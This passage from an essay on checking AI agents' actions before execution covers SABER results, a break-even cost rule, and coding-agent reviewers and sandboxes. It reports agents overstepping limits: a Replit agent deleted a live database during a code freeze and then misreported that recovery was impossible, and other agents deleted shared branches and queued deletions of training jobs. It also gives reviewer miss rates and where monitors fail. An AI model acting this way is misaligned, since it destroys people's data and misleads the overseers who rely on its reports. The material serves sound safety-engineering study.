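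| Customers place orders on A after the snapshot, and the agent then wipes A without copying them. | Those orders stay lost. |
| Customers have placed new orders on B by the time somebody notices the missing rows. | Writing the snapshot over B erases the new orders, so somebody has to merge the two. |
| The forgotten billing program finds A empty. | The program can run again, but the invoices are late. |
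| The agent copies the data to a server that outsiders can read. | The outsiders may keep what they have read. |
| Nobody notices the missing rows for 30 days. | There is nothing left to restore. |

The first two rows also depend on a good snapshot. If the harness makes the snapshot with the same faulty tool, it will be missing the same 40% of the rows. The harness should therefore make the snapshot with a different method, restore it once on a spare server, and compare the restored rows with those in A while A still has them.

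The snapshot doesn't detect a truncated copy, so somebody still has to run *check*. But the agent no longer has to run it before *delete*, because wiping A can be undone until the snapshot is deleted on day 30, and *check* only has to happen before then.

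## Deciding which steps to check first

The reason the agent can postpone *check* also applies to a task's other steps. A mistake will do little harm if the agent only reads a file or edits one that has a saved earlier version.

In selective verification, the agent works in an act-observe-revise loop as long as its steps are sensing actions or reversible actions. A checker examines every other action before the agent executes it. The agent is bold about cheap steps and cautious about the rest. This is a third position between the two regimes, and it has its own assumptions:

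1. Something can sort actions correctly before the agent executes them.
2. The unchecked steps do no lasting harm, even in combination.
3. The checker catches most of the errors in the remaining steps.
4. There are few enough of those steps for checking to be affordable.

The last assumption seems to hold for now. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's Claude models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, mostly without information about what the wider system did with each one.

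The other three can fail. A command's name may not reveal what it does, and calls that look harmless separately can together leak data. Small refundable bookings can together use up a budget, which a check of the whole plan would catch but a check of each step might miss. If the agent works entirely in a disposable copy, a plain loop works just as well without the extra checks.

### Which steps decide a run

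In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether state-changing steps matter more than others. They used τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline or shop customers.

They start from a successful reference run and compare another run of the same task with it. The first action at which the two runs differ is a "decisive deviation" if the second run fails. This doesn't prove that the deviation caused the failure, since the agent may have made a worse mistake later. For the statistical test they therefore used a simpler measure. If *M* is the number of state-changing calls in a run and *M*\* the number in the reference run, the distance between them is

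|*M* − *M*\*|.

They computed the same distance for all other calls, then used logistic regression to estimate how each distance affects the odds of success. These are the reductions in the odds for each additional call of difference:

| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, other | Retail, state-changing | Retail, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
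| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two largest figures, giving 92% for the airline and 96% for the shop. Three of the six effects for other calls were not statistically significant.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of success of 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by 92% gives 0.32 to 1, or a success rate of about 24%, which is a drop of about 56 points rather than 92. Reducing the original odds by 19% would leave the success rate at about 76%.

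The measure only counts calls, so an agent that refunds the wrong order has a distance of zero if the reference run also contains one refund, while an agent that gives up without changing anything has a positive distance. Part of the result also follows from how the tasks are scored. *VerifierBench* (2026) lists database checks among the scoring rules of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On a test scored this way, an unwanted cancellation changes the database and usually fails the task, but an unnecessary lookup leaves the database unchanged.

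So the regression is weak evidence about where agents' reasoning goes wrong. An agent that misreads a booking may make a wrong cancellation three steps later, and the regression will associate the failure with the cancellation. This limitation matters less for deciding where to put a check, because a check on the cancellation could stop the error no matter where it began.

Cuadron and colleagues also mention traces from SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of software repair tasks, in their abstract, but their published regressions cover only τ-bench. For software repair, they report only their safeguard's results.

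### What the SABER safeguard added

The safeguard, also called SABER, has three parts. Before a state-changing call, a second model describes the call in plain language and asks the user to confirm it, and the software reminds the agent of the relevant rules. The software also keeps summaries of earlier parts of the conversation and retrieves only the most relevant ones. State-changing calls made up 14% to 18% of all steps, so the user had to confirm about one step in six.

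Cuadron and colleagues also found that errors in τ-bench's reference answers limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. They corrected the tasks and ran the models on both versions. These are the success rates on the corrected version, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Airline, alone | Airline, with SABER | Retail, alone | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
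| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained most, and Claude did slightly worse on the shop tasks. With Qwen3-Thinking on the airline tasks, success rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with reminders alone, to 68.7% with confirmation alone, and to 78.7% with both. On the shop tasks, success was over 80% with either one alone, higher than with both. On SWE-bench Verified, where only the reminders applied because there was no user to ask, Qwen3-Thinking rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

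These results support checking state-changing steps, but SABER asks the user about all of them, including those the agent could easily undo. In the tests, a language model played the customer. It had the task's instructions and didn't get tired of answering, so a busy person might catch fewer mistakes.

### A rule for a single step

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on more than the type of action. The following rule is derived here from expected costs and does not come from a published source. It uses six quantities:

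- *q* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- *s* is the share of wrong actions that the check catches.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- *c* is the cost of running the check.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of good actions that the check blocks.
- *b* is the cost of wrongly blocking a good action.

Without a check, the expected loss is *qL*. With one, the agent always incurs *c*, still suffers the errors that the check misses, and sometimes loses time to a false alarm, for a total of

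*c* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fb*.

Checking first is better when this total is less than *qL*, which simplifies to

*q*·*s*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *q*)·*f*·*b*.

Suppose 2% of an agent's deletions are wrong and a check catches 90% of those. The check costs $0.50, blocks 5% of good deletions, and each false alarm costs $5. The right-hand side is then 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 = $0.745, whatever the agent is deleting:

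| What a wrong deletion costs | Expected saving, *qsL* | Expected cost of checking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (a customer database) | $180 | $0.745 | check first |
| $2 (a temporary file) | $0.036 | $0.745 | don't check |

The break-even loss is about $41.

Being able to undo a step reliably lowers *L*. If restoring a snapshot of the database costs $30 in staff time and always works, the expected saving falls to $0.54, and checking before the deletion is no longer worthwhile. But if one restore in a hundred fails and the full $10,000 is lost, the average loss is about $130. The expected saving then rises to $2.33, which makes the check worthwhile again, so an untested backup is a poor reason to skip it.

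The rule also shows why some checks are useless. If the agent rereads "copy OK" to find out whether the copy is complete, *s* is close to zero, and no value of *L* makes the check worthwhile.

In a related argument for checking early, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) says that an agent can recover from a wrongly refused action by retrying or repairing it, but may not recover from a harmful one. This is true if *b* is small, but on HotpotQA interruptions spoiled correct answers, which shows that *b* can be as large as the value of the whole task.

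### When even a passed check is not enough

The rule compares checking with going ahead, but an agent can also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this third choice. Its example is a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. If it can't confirm the address, it shouldn't ship the item.

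They prove that, as the possible loss grows, the best choice can move from proceeding to checking and then to declining without a check. The check is eventually skipped because it is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. With the numbers above, an action that passes the check still has about a 0.21% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost $1 million, the remaining expected loss is about $2,100. If declining costs only $500, the agent should decline even after a successful check, so it has no reason to run the check.

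On simulated tasks, choosing checks by their value reduced the resources used for checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. The rate of harm was about the same, at 7.0% and 6.8%. The method needs estimates of how often stored facts are wrong and how reliable each check is. The simple rule has the same weakness, because *q* is usually unknown.

### What coding agents check

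Commercial coding agents now use a form of selective verification. In plan mode, Anthropic's Claude Code presents a plan for approval before it changes anything. With permission prompts, it asks the user about individual actions. In auto mode, a classifier, which is another language model, decides in the user's place whether to allow an action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of agent actions. Tools that can't change state run freely. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them in version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier for approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous.

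OpenAI's Codex instead runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. The reviewer never examines routine actions that the sandbox allows, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, so it can miss a mistaken deletion of project files.

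Cursor, another coding tool, lets its classifier open files before it decides whether to block an action, because a command such as "python script.py" doesn't show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

### Misses and false alarms

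Permission prompts seem to be a weak check in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. People may read a plan more carefully than a prompt they have seen many times, but they may also find more to disagree with in a plan, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company has an interest in this result, and the testers had none of their own data at risk, but the decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading the prompts.

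The published error rates for automatic reviewers vary widely:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast first filter | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first two rows use 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions, and 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Only actions that the fast filter flags reach the second stage, where the classifier reasons before deciding. The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The Codex figures come from synthetic dangerous cases and from requests that users had approved.

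The last row comes from an outside test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used tasks such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, and varied how precisely the user named the target. The tests in the table differ too much to rank the products, but *s* depends on how explicit the user is.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely less on checking actions beforehand and more on monitoring, which works only for mistakes they can still reverse.

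### Running the command before approving it

A reviewer that reads only the command can't sort actions reliably. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary build files. The project's settings define what the command deletes, and in one project that could include the source code.

The CAPER system runs each command in a sandbox with a snapshot and no network access, then gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot. The check therefore happens after the command runs but before its effects are final.

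The researchers built 102 tasks with a harmful action hidden inside a project tool, and paired each with a version in which the tool was harmless. They also used 682 tasks from *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark that has nothing to do with the safeguard of the same name. The table includes YoloFS, a file system from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that shows the agent its changes after each command and lets it undo them:

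| Method | Harm, hidden-action tasks | Harmless versions blocked | Harm, SABER benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – | 19.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | – | 21.2% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% |

When CAPER replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with nothing else changed, harm on the hidden-action tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The improvement came from the report, not from a stricter reviewer. Without the report, CAPER's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

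YoloFS shows the limits of relying on the agent to undo its own actions. In 36 of the 102 runs, the agent never reversed anything, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. On the SABER benchmark, YoloFS did slightly worse than requiring no approval, which Wu and colleagues attribute to leaked credentials that undoing cannot take back.

CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks, and its model calls cost $0.019 per task. If those calls were the only cost of checking, and *q* and *b* stayed as above, the break-even loss would drop from $41 to about $4. At that price, a designer can check many more steps and has less need to prioritize them. But CAPER can restore only what is inside its sandbox, so it couldn't test deleting a database on a remote server unless someone first supplied a copy.

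### Two losses and a near miss

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software platform Replit. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had told it to show all proposed changes before making them.

A check before the command ran would have prevented the deletion if software had enforced it, for example by refusing all changes to the live database during the freeze. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's context. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) likewise treats an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. A monitor that counted records after each command would have detected the deletion immediately, but too late to stop it.

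The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin would have had the data back sooner if he had got the list of available backups from the platform instead of the agent.

The second case comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a version-control system). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and deleted them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

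The useful check here was to show the user the list of branches and ask before deleting them. VAL would not have helped, because deleting the branches was a legal way to reach the goal as the agent understood it, and monitoring would not have helped because every command worked as intended. The agent could easily have prepared an undo by recording which commit, or saved version, each branch pointed to and keeping those commits. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone restored the branches.

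In the near miss, also at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The auto mode classifier blocked the commands. A monitor would have raised the alarm only after the jobs had stopped, and restarting them would have recovered only the work saved by the last checkpoint.

The right safeguard is easy to name after the fact, and these cases don't show how often each one would be needed. Newspapers report that an agent deleted a company database, but they don't report the thousands of sessions in which an agent deleted the right files. The story would read the same whether such a loss happened once in a thousand runs or once in ten million. Companies also choose which internal incidents to publish, and Anthropic used the near miss to promote its classifier.

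The cases therefore can't show *q*, the chance that an action is wrong, or whether agents destroy data more often than people with the same access do. An operator could estimate *q* by logging every deletion, including the uneventful ones, and having someone review a random sample.
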